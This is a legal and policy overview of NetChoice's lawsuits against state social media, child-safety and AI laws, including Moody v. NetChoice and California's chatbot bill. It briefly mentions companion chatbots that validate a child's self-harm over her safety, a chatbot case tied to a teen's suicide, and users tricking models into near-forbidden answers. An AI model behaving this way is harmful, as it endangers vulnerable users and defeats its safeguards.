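# Chris Marchese and NetChoice's lawsuits against state technology and AI laws

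## Who Chris Marchese is and how NetChoice's lawsuits work

Chris Marchese is an American lawyer who founded the litigation arm of NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies in Washington, D.C. NetChoice sues states over laws on social media, children's online safety and digital business, usually before the laws take effect. It mainly argues that these laws violate the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. NetChoice also lobbies against state bills on artificial intelligence, though most of its statements on AI come from Marchese's colleagues or from coalition letters.

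### Career and views

Marchese studied history and political science at Boston College and law at George Mason University, where he now teaches as an adjunct professor. He started out as a communications assistant at FIRE, a free-speech group, and clerked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to NetChoice's biography of him, *Chris Marchese*. He also worked at the US Chamber Litigation Center, the legal arm of the country's largest business lobby. The permanent legal team he later built inside NetChoice, also a lobbying organisation, looks much like the Chamber's.

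Marchese joined NetChoice in 2019. According to an early speaker biography, also titled *Chris Marchese*, he managed its suits against Florida, Texas and Maryland as counsel. In 2023, when NetChoice had four active federal suits, he founded the NetChoice Litigation Center and became its director. He promised in the launch announcement that the Center would be "the go-to source for the future of American tech litigation". He later shared the directorship with a colleague, Paul Taske.

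Marchese is now Vice President of Litigation and Legal Strategy. NetChoice's notice of his promotion is undated, but a NetChoice announcement that Targeted News Service dates to 17 June 2026 uses the new title. Taske now runs the Center day to day as its sole director and "oversees and manages operations" across the lawsuits, according to the staff page *Paul Taske*. Marchese's role has become broader and less clearly defined. It includes ties with startups and West Coast companies, work abroad, and new advisory councils on subjects such as AI and platform design.

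Marchese treats online speech and commerce as one cause, a view he repeats often. His NetChoice biography quotes him as saying that the internet "lets any voice or any business reach the entire country", and that this "deserves protecting". When a judge struck down an Ohio law limiting children's use of social media, he said in a statement included in The Washington Times' collection *Chris Marchese* that the ruling confirmed that websites have a constitutional right "to disseminate content" and that Americans have one to engage with lawful speech online. These are separate rights, one belonging to companies and the other to their users, and much of the argument about NetChoice concerns how closely the two are connected.

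He can also overstate what NetChoice has won. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, its 2024 decision on content-moderation laws in Florida and Texas, the Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law could stand. Marchese said afterward that the Court had "agreed with all our First Amendment arguments". The topic list for his interview on the Tech Policy Podcast, *Everything NetChoice*, is a looser guide to his themes. It includes "NetChoice speaks for you!" and a line calling age-gating the web a "bad idea then; bad idea now". Corbin Barthold, who used to host that podcast, has since joined the Center as a senior fellow. In NetChoice's announcement, Marchese welcomed him and named "the next generation of AI regulation" among the legal battles ahead.

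### Members, money and growth

NetChoice was founded in 2001. Its members include Amazon, Automattic, Discord, Google, Meta, Netflix, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, TikTok, X and YouTube (Sugue, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, 2026). It had 37 members in 2021, according to its *2021 In Review* (2022), which also quotes Politico's description of the group as tech's "most aggressive lobbying presence in DC".

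Lawsuits were at first a small part of NetChoice's work. NetChoice's *About Us* mentions an early suit against Maine over a law restricting how minors could use online services. NetChoice won an injunction, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. NetChoice later sued six states over internet sales taxes and Maryland over a digital tax. Lawsuits became more central in 2021, when Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting political speech. NetChoice sued both states together with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another tech trade group.

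In the same period, the industry lost its main lobbying group in Washington, the Internet Association. Isaiah Poritz, a Bloomberg Law reporter, explained in Marketplace's *How NetChoice became Big Tech's ally against social media regulation* (2024) that the group dissolved over antitrust questions, which set companies like Google against companies like Yelp that depend on Google. NetChoice took its place. Republican legislators listened to NetChoice because of its free-market outlook, even as it fought their bills, and it was not afraid of public disputes. Poritz thought this gave "cover" to member companies that would rather not argue about child safety in their own names.

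Its income changed just as abruptly. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Netchoice* show revenue of $3.2 million in 2020, $14.6 million in 2021, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023. Impala's *NetChoice*, a profile on a grant-research site, gives $22.6 million for 2024. Nearly all of the revenue through 2023 came from contributions. Staff pay made up less than 7% of the $31.6 million that NetChoice spent in 2022, so most of the budget went outside the organisation. Law firms probably received a good part of it, though ProPublica's summary doesn't list legal fees separately.

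It is harder to establish who funds NetChoice. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit filings, lists one grant, $518,750 from CCIA in 2022 for "Cooperative Efforts on Platform Litigation", which was about 1.5% of NetChoice's revenue that year. The rest presumably comes mostly from member companies, as it generally does at trade associations, but these filing summaries do not show how much Meta or Google contributes.

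By September 2024, NetChoice had filed ten suits against new state laws and won temporary injunctions in nine. Clark (2024), in *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States*, called it the industry's "chief litigator". The promotion notice puts the number of active cases at 25, while Marchese's biography still lists ten, which is out of date. The figure of 25 may be slightly low, because NetChoice filed at least three more suits in November 2026: one against New York over warning labels, then two on 24 November, against Vermont's design code and New York's limits on feeds for minors.

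### The course of a lawsuit

The Vermont case began in a typical way. The state passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027. The act requires websites to assess whether minors are likely to use them, to apply "proportionate age assurance" (estimating or verifying a user's age), and to meet a duty of care in how their design and use of data affect minors. When Governor Phil Scott signed it, he acknowledged that it might be challenged in court. The attorney general published final rules in October 2026, and NetChoice sued her in federal court the next month.

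NetChoice names the attorney general as defendant because states are generally immune from such suits in federal court, but a judge can order an official not to enforce an unconstitutional law. For example, NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) over a Minnesota social media law names Attorney General Keith Ellison and the state's health commissioner, and challenges provisions that were to take effect on 1 July 2026.

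Lawyers call this a pre-enforcement challenge. Carl Szabo, then NetChoice's general counsel, told Poritz that litigation was a last resort, but that state legislatures can turn a bill into law within a week, too fast for lobbyists to stop it. But because NetChoice sues before anyone has paid a fine, it has to persuade the court with evidence that the law will harm its members.

NetChoice must also show that it may sue, since it is a trade group and Vermont's law regulates websites. A group's right to sue on behalf of its members is called associational standing. Under the Supreme Court's test from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), at least one member must be able to sue in its own right, the interests at stake must relate to the group's purpose, and the case must not require individual members to take part. The last condition is hardest to meet when a claim depends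 on the details of how each company's service works.

NetChoice then usually asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case proceeds. The judge considers whether NetChoice is likely to win, whether its members would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the hardships to each side compare, and what serves the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide the other factors. On 27 February 2026, for example, a federal judge in Virginia found that NetChoice would probably succeed and blocked a law limiting children to an hour of social media a day without parental permission. By May the parties were arguing over whether to suspend her order, according to the timeline in Law360's *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares*. Because a preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, nine such injunctions are not final victories.

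Whichever side loses can appeal. Ohio appealed the ruling that Marchese had welcomed, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, sided with the state. NetChoice then persuaded the same court to keep the law on hold, according to NetChoice's *Litigation Center* page. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that NetChoice previewed its petition to the Supreme Court in October. In Tennessee, the lower court denied NetChoice's request, NetChoice appealed, and the Sixth Circuit threw out that ruling.

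Some cases reach a final judgment. A Louisiana court permanently blocked that state's age-verification law in December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback*, but that case too is now on appeal. The ACLU (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and FIRE, Marchese's old employer, are among the outside groups taking part as friends of the court. Other cases go on for years. In June 2026, five years after he first blocked the law, the judge in the 2021 Florida case refused to rule for either side without a trial, as Masnick and Gellis report in *ccia*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt.

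### The legal tests

Much of that delay comes from NetChoice's preference for facial challenges. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is unconstitutional across its range of applications, so a court should block it as a whole. An as-applied challenge is a claim that the law is unconstitutional as enforced against a particular party or activity. Masnick says in *netchoice v. paxton* that a company bringing an as-applied challenge effectively has to wait until the state uses the law against it. That is a little too strict, since a credible threat of enforcement can be enough.

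*Moody* made facial challenges harder. A court must now work out everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and strike the law down only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the rest. For a law that might reach news feeds, direct messages and payment apps, that requires a very large factual record. As-applied claims avoid this problem but run into the standing rule above, because they may need evidence from each member about its own service. A state can therefore defeat either kind of challenge on these grounds without showing that its law is a good one.

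If the court reaches the merits, the parties next dispute which level of scrutiny applies. A content-based law, which regulates speech because of its subject or message, normally faces strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. A law that burdens speech regardless of its content faces intermediate scrutiny. States win far more often under this test, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

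So each side argues for the category that helps its case. NetChoice says Vermont's act forces websites to police speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supports the act, replies in *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* that NetChoice is "reimagining content-neutral data and design regulations as limits on content". Both descriptions are plausible, because a duty of care toward minors can be a rule about autoplay and default settings, or it can push a site to hide upsetting posts, depending on how the state enforces it.

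Warning labels raise the separate issue of compelled speech, which is speech the government forces a private party to make. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) objects on NetChoice's behalf to "state-scripted" messages on social media sites. Courts are usually hostile to such mandates, but they apply a looser test when a business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. The parties disagree about whether social media harms young people, and the choice of test may depend on that dispute.

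NetChoice also has a non-constitutional argument based on Section 230, a 1996 federal law. Ari Cohn explained on a FIRE podcast that the law has two main provisions. The first prevents a website from being treated as the publisher of what its users post, so a person defamed in a post can generally sue the author but not the site. The second protects sites that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. Because federal law overrides conflicting state law, Section 230 can defeat a state statute that makes platforms liable for users' posts, but it is less help against rules aimed at a company's own design choices. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, sits on NetChoice's board.

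### Whose rights NetChoice defends

Critics say NetChoice invokes users' rights as a cover for the interests of the companies that fund it. NetChoice "exists to fight for its Big Tech members", Megan Iorio of EPIC said in an interview excerpted in EPIC's *Marketplace* (2024). She reads its briefs to mean that no privacy law with real limits on the use of data would survive NetChoice's version of the First Amendment. She has since added that its influence "stems from its threats to sue lawmakers" over bills the companies dislike, which would mean that the prospect of a lawsuit affects legislation before NetChoice files one.

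Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* reports that in 2024 NetChoice gave $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a group opposing the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. This was more than three quarters of the money the group raised that year. In 2023 NetChoice provided all of the $210,000 raised by another group, the Stop Child Predators Coalition. Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024) accuses Snap and X of endorsing the same federal bill in public while funding litigation to block it through NetChoice. The memorandum overstates its case, since the bill had not become law and there was nothing to challenge in court, but there is a real gap between what a member says and what its trade association does.

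NetChoice usually replies that an unconstitutional law protects no one, because a court will block it and the years spent defending it will not make children safer. In the Vermont case, Taske goes further, saying the act "would actively prevent websites from using information to remove underage accounts". NetChoice also has defenders outside the industry. Calvert (2024), in *Flipping Frames on the New York Times's NetChoice Profile*, complained that the newspaper's "backed by tech giants" framing made readers suspicious of arguments that courts were largely accepting. He thought NetChoice was holding judges to old First Amendment principles rather than trying to redefine speech, as the Times had suggested.

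Whether a legal argument is sound does not depend on who pays for the brief, but the critics are asking whether users would choose these cases for themselves. The answer varies by case. An adult who does not want to upload an identity document to read a forum has much the same interest as the forum's owner. The user's stake is harder to find in NetChoice's suit against Illinois's digital advertising tax, or in a challenge to limits on what a company may do with a child's data. NetChoice is fairly open about representing both sets of interests. On its page, the Center promises to defend both "the rights of Americans and our world-leading tech industry", and in the promotion notice NetChoice praises Marchese for connecting "litigation strategy with membership growth". The law of standing requires some of this openness, because NetChoice can bring these cases only by showing that its member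 companies have something to lose.

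## Whether ranked feeds and AI outputs are protected speech

NetChoice's strongest argument is that a social media company is like a newspaper editor. Other people write most of an opinion page, but choosing what to print and where to put it is the newspaper's own speech. Facebook and YouTube also choose among other people's posts, though at far greater scale and mostly by software. If this counts as editing, a state that dictates what goes into a feed has the same constitutional problem as one that dictates what goes on an opinion page.

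### The Florida and Texas laws

Both 2021 laws responded to complaints by conservatives that large platforms were suppressing their views. Florida's law covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It bars them from banning political candidates, pushing down posts by or about candidates, or acting against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes. Platforms must also moderate "in a consistent manner" and send a user a "thorough rationale" within seven days of removing or altering a post.

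The Texas law is simpler and broader. It bars platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or otherwise disfavoring a post because of its viewpoint. Texas's solicitor general said, for example, that a platform could delete every post about Al-Qaeda but could not delete only the favorable ones.

District judges blocked both laws. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, mostly agreed because it saw moderation as editorial judgment. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that moderation is "not speech." The Supreme Court took both cases to settle the disagreement.

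### What *Moody* decided

Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). She started with older cases about whether government can make private parties carry someone else's message. Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to criticism, and Massachusetts could not make the organizers of a parade admit a gay and lesbian group. But a shopping mall had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to let military recruiters in. The results depended on whether the private party was expressing something of its own that the forced inclusion would change.

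Kagan treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage like the newspaper and the parade. Both companies have written standards about what they disfavor and build them into the software that ranks and removes posts. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed. Kagan found it irrelevant that the platforms carry nearly everything else, since the parade organizers had also let almost everyone march. She also rejected Texas's aim of creating a better balance of viewpoints, holding that a government may not alter private speech to get one.

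The Court nevertheless vacated both appellate rulings, including the one NetChoice had won. Neither the parties nor the lower courts had worked through everything the laws covered, as a facial challenge requires. The laws might reach Gmail's spam filter or customer reviews on Etsy. Delivering a direct message probably involves less editorial choice than composing a feed, so the same provision could be valid for messages but not for feeds. Kagan wrote that having to separate the valid applications from the invalid ones was, for NetChoice, "the price of its decision to challenge the laws as a whole".

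NetChoice describes the decision on its case timeline as a ruling "in NetChoice's favor on our core First Amendment arguments". That is fair for the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube, but NetChoice won no ruling about other services. Only five justices joined the part of the opinion that applied the editing principle to the two feeds, and one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately about its limits. Goldman (2024), a law professor writing in the Cato Institute's review of the Court's term, called the opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online" but expected a final resolution to take years.

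In a footnote, Kagan left open the most important question, which is whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent standards about content. Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write software to find them, the software carries out their choice and the First Amendment protects it. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also left for a later case whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool determine what is hateful.

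EPIC's McBrien (2024) concluded in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the Court would protect mainly curation that enforces a platform's content rules. This reads too much into the footnote, which leaves the question open. But the footnote did give states a better way to defend their next laws, by arguing that the laws regulated personalization and not viewpoints.

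### Florida's case goes to trial

Florida used a version of this defense for its 2021 law, arguing that platforms choose posts mainly by predicting what will keep each user watching, and that algorithms do this without human involvement. Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida disagreed in his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). He held that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", which combines human judgment and AI, because people write the standards and build them into the algorithms.

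But Hinkle thought Barrett's question mattered at the next step, when a court decides whether the state has justified its rule. If a platform's main activity is showing people whatever keeps them engaged, a state might be able to regulate it in ways that would be unconstitutional elsewhere. In NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072*, Taske emphasized that Florida's central argument "did not survive". That is true, but a platform can still lose even if its feed is speech. The Supreme Court has treated cable companies as editors and still upheld a rule making them carry local stations. White (2026) reports in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* that in October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a separate law on children's social media use, which the court thought was content-neutral and probably valid.

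After *Moody*, NetChoice and its co-plaintiff CCIA added a claim they called as-applied, but it covered every member website that curates users' posts. Hinkle called this a "quasi-facial" challenge, which must meet the demanding standard for facial challenges as to everyone it covers other than the plaintiff. Because the evidence was still in dispute, he sent the case to a bench trial scheduled for September (Atkins, 2026, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*).

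Hinkle nonetheless harshly criticized parts of the law. One provision forbids using an algorithm to place a candidate's posts ahead of or below others. Every post in a feed is ahead of or below some other post, so he found compliance "literally impossible" for any platform that stays open. He added that a single platform challenging only the vagueness of this provision and the consistency rule might well have won without a trial.

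### California's SB 976

The breadth of its challenge hurt NetChoice more in California. SB 976, passed in 2024, bars websites from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers posts that a site selects or ranks using information about the user or the user's device. Minors can still search for anything or see a feed made up only of accounts they have chosen to follow. An important difference from Texas's law is that sites may still remove hate speech under their own standards.

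The district court blocked two provisions, and California did not appeal that part of the ruling. The Ninth Circuit decided the rest in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025).

| Provision of SB 976 | Status after the September 2025 ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalized feeds | Survives | NetChoice lacked standing for its as-applied claim and evidence for its facial claim |
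| Like counts hidden by default | Blocked | Content-based; fails strict scrutiny |
| Private accounts by default | Survives | Content-neutral; passes intermediate scrutiny |
| Age assurance from 2027 | Undecided | California had not yet written the rules |
| Limits on notifications to minors | Blocked | District court ruling, not appealed |
| Annual reports on numbers of minors | Blocked | District court ruling, not appealed |

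Nelson placed personalized feeds on a spectrum. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. An algorithm that only gives users what their behavior suggests they want "probably is not expressive". A court therefore has to know how each company's algorithm works. NetChoice had named six platforms that it thought the law covered, but it supplied sworn statements about the workings of only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The claim depended on evidence from individual members, so NetChoice lacked associational standing.

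The facial challenge also failed for lack of evidence. NetChoice had to show how the law applied across the internet, and Nelson wondered whether it covered ESPN.com, chess.com or Airbnb. He admitted that current doctrine "may make such a showing unrealistic".

Nelson was reviewing a preliminary decision, and on standing he asked only whether the district judge had ruled reasonably. He did not hold that personalized feeds fall outside the First Amendment. The California Attorney General's Office called the result an "early win" in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025), which is about right. In its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), NetChoice asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had narrowed *Moody* without giving courts a workable test. It has a point, because Nelson described the two ends of the spectrum but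 did not say how much human direction is enough for protection, and most commercial feeds probably fall between them.

A facial challenge could still succeed against the like-count provision. Every covered site had to hide like counts from minors, so the court needed no evidence about any site's algorithm. Nelson found the rule content-based because it stopped sites from conveying a particular message, the number of likes a post had received. The rule was not the least restrictive option because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

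### Whether broad suits backfire

Critics of NetChoice's strategy argue that a trade group gives courts an easy reason to rule against it when it challenges a whole law before the law takes effect. Barrett made a similar point in *Moody*, advising NetChoice's members to challenge the laws as applied to particular functions such as the News Feed. The Florida and California cases give the critics a good deal of support. The Florida case still has no final judgment, and Hinkle's comment about a single platform suggests that a narrower case could have moved faster. In California, NetChoice's thin record led to an appellate opinion that other states can now cite when they regulate algorithms.

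NetChoice's defenders blame others for the extra trial. In Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026), Masnick blames the Supreme Court. The delay has done little harm to NetChoice's members in Florida, because the state has continued to comply with the injunction against the main provisions. A successful facial challenge also protects small websites that could not afford their own lawsuits, while a company that wins an as-applied challenge may protect only itself.

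The criticism seems right for laws on personalized feeds, where the answer may depend on how each service works. It is much weaker for a rule that requires the same thing of every site, as the like-count ruling shows. Meta, Google and TikTok later filed their own suits against SB 976, which avoids the associational standing problem because each company can submit evidence about its own algorithm. But each may have to disclose how its ranking works, and must argue in its own name for showing personalized feeds to children, both of which the companies avoided when their trade association sued for them.

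### Who is speaking when a chatbot answers

Generative AI makes the question harder because a chatbot composes text itself rather than arranging posts that people wrote, as a feed does. Nelson called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own" and did not discuss it further.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs. He published the paper in March 2026 while at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, before he joined NetChoice, so it does not state NetChoice's position. However, he had already filed a brief supporting NetChoice in *Moody*.

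Barthold begins with the user's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court held that a city could not make a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books on his shelves, because he would stock fewer books and his customers would have less to read. Barthold concludes that readers may judge a text for themselves wherever it came from, and that a state cannot get around this right by pressuring the company that supplies it.

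His other argument extends *Moody*. Barthold considers it an editorial choice when a developer decides what data to train a model on, what behavior to reward and what the model should refuse to do. His example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 generated images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People were angry with Google because they took the images to reflect its opinions, and Google soon changed the system.

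Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that when a chatbot answers, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer did not write the answer, could not have predicted it and may disagree with it. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's speech. In his view, the user isn't the speaker either, since people consult a chatbot to get something they had not already thought of. The software has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it makes no difference that the developer is a company.

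Salib would still give AI outputs some protection, because people have an interest in hearing speech even when the speaker has no rights, and because they use AI as a tool for their own speech. But he thinks courts should apply more lenient tests to laws that burden these interests. His main concern is safety. A ban on instructions for making the nerve agent VX might survive strict scrutiny, he writes, but users can often trick a model into giving answers close to the forbidden ones. An effective law would therefore also have to cover related but less dangerous outputs, perhaps instructions for making tear gas or rat poison, and strict scrutiny might not allow that.

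Both men accept that users have an interest in what a chatbot tells them, so much depends on how strong that interest is when the speaker has no rights. *Lamont* supports Barthold's position, because the Court protected the American reader even though the propaganda came from abroad. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which Barthold calls "a wash", is less helpful to him. In that case the Court recognized that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist, but did not give him a right to enter the country and speak to them.

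On the developer's side, each argument works better for some laws than for others. If a state ordered chatbots to praise its governor, it would override a deliberate choice about what the product should say, and Barthold's comparison with editing would be hard to reject. Salib's account fits better when a model gives out a poison recipe that its developer tried to suppress. The Gemini episode supports both arguments, because Google could change what the system produced but evidently had not meant it to produce those images.

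Courts have said little so far about whether AI outputs are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide, and the company invoked the First Amendment. Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case. As Barthold recounts, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she relied on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. He thinks she treated a question Barrett had left open as if Barrett had answered it. The case later settled, so the ruling remains one trial court's early decision, which other judges are free to reject.

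### The factual-accuracy rule in AB 1064

California's AB 1064 shows how much the choice between these theories could matter. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Zachary Lilly, NetChoice's deputy director of state and federal affairs, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) objected that the bill banned these chatbots for minors unless they could "prioritize factual accuracy". He argued that this would make the government the judge of what is true and would remove expressions of religious faith that nobody can fact-check.

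The bill's wording was narrower than Lilly's quotation suggests. According to a California Legislature analysis, the provision concerned chatbots that put "validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires over factual accuracy" or over the child's safety. If a child tells a chatbot that she is fat and should stop eating, and the chatbot agrees in order to please her, the rule would apply to that flattery, and few people would see this as the state policing opinion. But if she says God answers her prayers and the chatbot agrees, someone has to decide whether her belief is accurate before deciding whether the chatbot broke the rule. Lilly's objection therefore has some force, though less than he claimed.

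Under Barthold's theory the rule is content-based, and California would have to show that nothing less restrictive could protect children. The like-count ruling suggests this would be difficult, since the Ninth Circuit readily pointed to voluntary filters as an alternative. Under Salib's theory the state would face an easier test and would probably win on the first example. The second would still be a problem for the state because the child has her own interest in discussing her religion.

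Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025) quotes his concern that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Lilly had similarly warned that many companies would drop their products for children rather than risk breaking the law.

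## Age checks, parental consent and design rules for children

Most of NetChoice's recent cases concern laws about children. Some of these laws require a platform to check users' ages or get a parent's consent before a child opens an account. Others regulate how a service treats minors who already use it, for example through its privacy settings.

### The case on each side

NetChoice first argues that these laws burden adults. A site can't identify its fifteen-year-olds without learning something about everyone else's age, so a law about children may force adults to show identification before they read or post something lawful. On its page about the Ohio case, NetChoice objects that people's right to share and receive information would depend on "their willingness to hand over their most sensitive, personal data". Some people would stay away instead, especially those who want to remain anonymous.

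NetChoice also says these laws replace parents' judgment with the state's. Minors have First Amendment rights, and parents can already restrict devices, apps and home networks. A mother who is happy for her son to use Reddit must still complete the state's procedure before he can have an account.

States answer that they regulate accounts and product design rather than ideas. Opening an account means accepting a contract. Facebook's terms, for example, let Meta show a user's name and picture next to ads. The law has long treated children's contracts differently from adults', and the Ohio Attorney General's *Appeal Brief* (2025) argues on this basis that a parental-consent rule regulates conduct, not speech. States also say that companies design their products to be hard to stop using. ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026) quotes Jon Husted,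 Ohio's lieutenant governor when the law passed, as calling social media "intentionally addictive".

It is hard to separate regulating children's accounts from regulating the ideas they see. When Ohio won its appeal in June 2026, Attorney General Andy Wilson said that parents should "get a say in what kids see online" (Ohio Attorney General, *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case*, 2026). His description makes the law sound like a regulation of speech.

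NetChoice's argument about identification is also weaker in Ohio than elsewhere. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) records that the state's lawyer told the trial court the act was "a self-reporting statute", under which a company need not check whether a child is lying about her age. FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* nevertheless says that all users, including adults, would have to verify their ages. The argument fits Georgia's law better, which expressly requires platforms to verify everyone's age.

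### The evidence of harm

Ohio relied heavily on a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General. One study the advisory cites followed 6,595 American adolescents aged 12 to 15 and adjusted for their earlier mental health. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor outcomes such as symptoms of depression and anxiety. In another survey, eighth and tenth graders averaged three and a half hours a day.

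Two other studies provide better evidence about cause and effect. Facebook reached American colleges at different times, which let researchers compare campuses that had it with campuses that did not. Its arrival coincided with a 9% rise in depression over the baseline and a 12% rise in anxiety. In a randomized trial, people who deactivated a platform for four weeks reported a gain in well-being about 25–40% as large as that from treatments such as self-help or group therapy. But the first study covered college students and the second covered young adults and older people, so neither tested the children these laws restrict.

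The advisory acknowledges that most of the research is correlational and reports a range of results. Another study that Ohio submitted reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found small or negligible links between social media use and well-being. It also says that moderate, supervised use may be better than none for some older teenagers. Researchers complain that the companies don't give them access to the platforms' data, which accounts for part of the uncertainty. NetChoice and Ohio agreed to skip discovery and expert testimony, so no expert had to defend these findings in court.

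NetChoice compares Ohio's record with the one in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California's studies showed correlations at best, with tiny effects such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Ohio's evidence is clearly stronger and supports concern about heavy use, but none of the studies the Ohio judges discuss tested whether parental consent reduces the time a child spends online or the harm that follows.

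### California's design code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 is broader than parental-consent laws. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a company would have to write a report on how the feature might harm children, including by showing them harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The company would also have to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Privacy settings would have to be high by default. The act bars uses of a child's data that are "materially detrimental" to the child, and it bans "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

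NetChoice sued, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole act in September 2023. The Ninth Circuit upheld only part of her order in August 2024. It agreed that requiring the reports probably violated the First Amendment, because companies had to give opinions about which content might harm children and then act on those opinions. Every covered business faced the same requirement, so a facial challenge could succeed. For most of the remaining provisions, the court told Freeman to do the fuller analysis that *Moody* had just required. In March 2025 she again blocked the whole act.

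The Ninth Circuit narrowed that injunction on 12 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice had not proved enough to block the definition of who is covered or the age-estimation rule. But the court agreed that the data-use limits and the ban on dark patterns were probably too vague, and they remain blocked. The case went back to Freeman. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), noted that California had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round, and thought the act might stay unenforced for some time.

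Supporters of the act saw the decision as a turning point. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) called it the court's "third rebuke of NetChoice's overbroad litigation tactics". Johnson's *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) described an important shift in the law. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and filed a brief supporting California. They are right that NetChoice's evidence fell short, but the age-estimation rule survived only for that reason, and the court has not held it constitutional. The vagueness ruling may do states less lasting damage, since a legislature can pass a new law with more precise terms.

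### Age checks after *Paxton*

In 2025 NetChoice won three permanent injunctions against laws restricting minors' access to social media. Federal judges blocked Arkansas's law on 31 March, Ohio's on 16 April and Louisiana's on 15 December. In its review of the year, NetChoice (2025) says the Louisiana decision was also its first permanent win against limits on advertising to minors. The state could not identify a single harmful ad on a social media site.

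Between the second and third of these wins, the Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it voted six to three in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to verify ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do it. He considered the burden on adults incidental, so he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the strict scrutiny the Court had used in earlier cases about online pornography.

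*Paxton* does not settle the social media cases, because children have a constitutional right to most of what appears on Instagram or YouTube but not to pornography. ACLU of Ohio's *Netchoice, LLC v. Yost (amicus)* relies on this difference when it says that Ohio's law is not limited to adult-only sites. Still, *Paxton* makes it harder to argue that a law deserves strict scrutiny merely because it makes adults prove their age.

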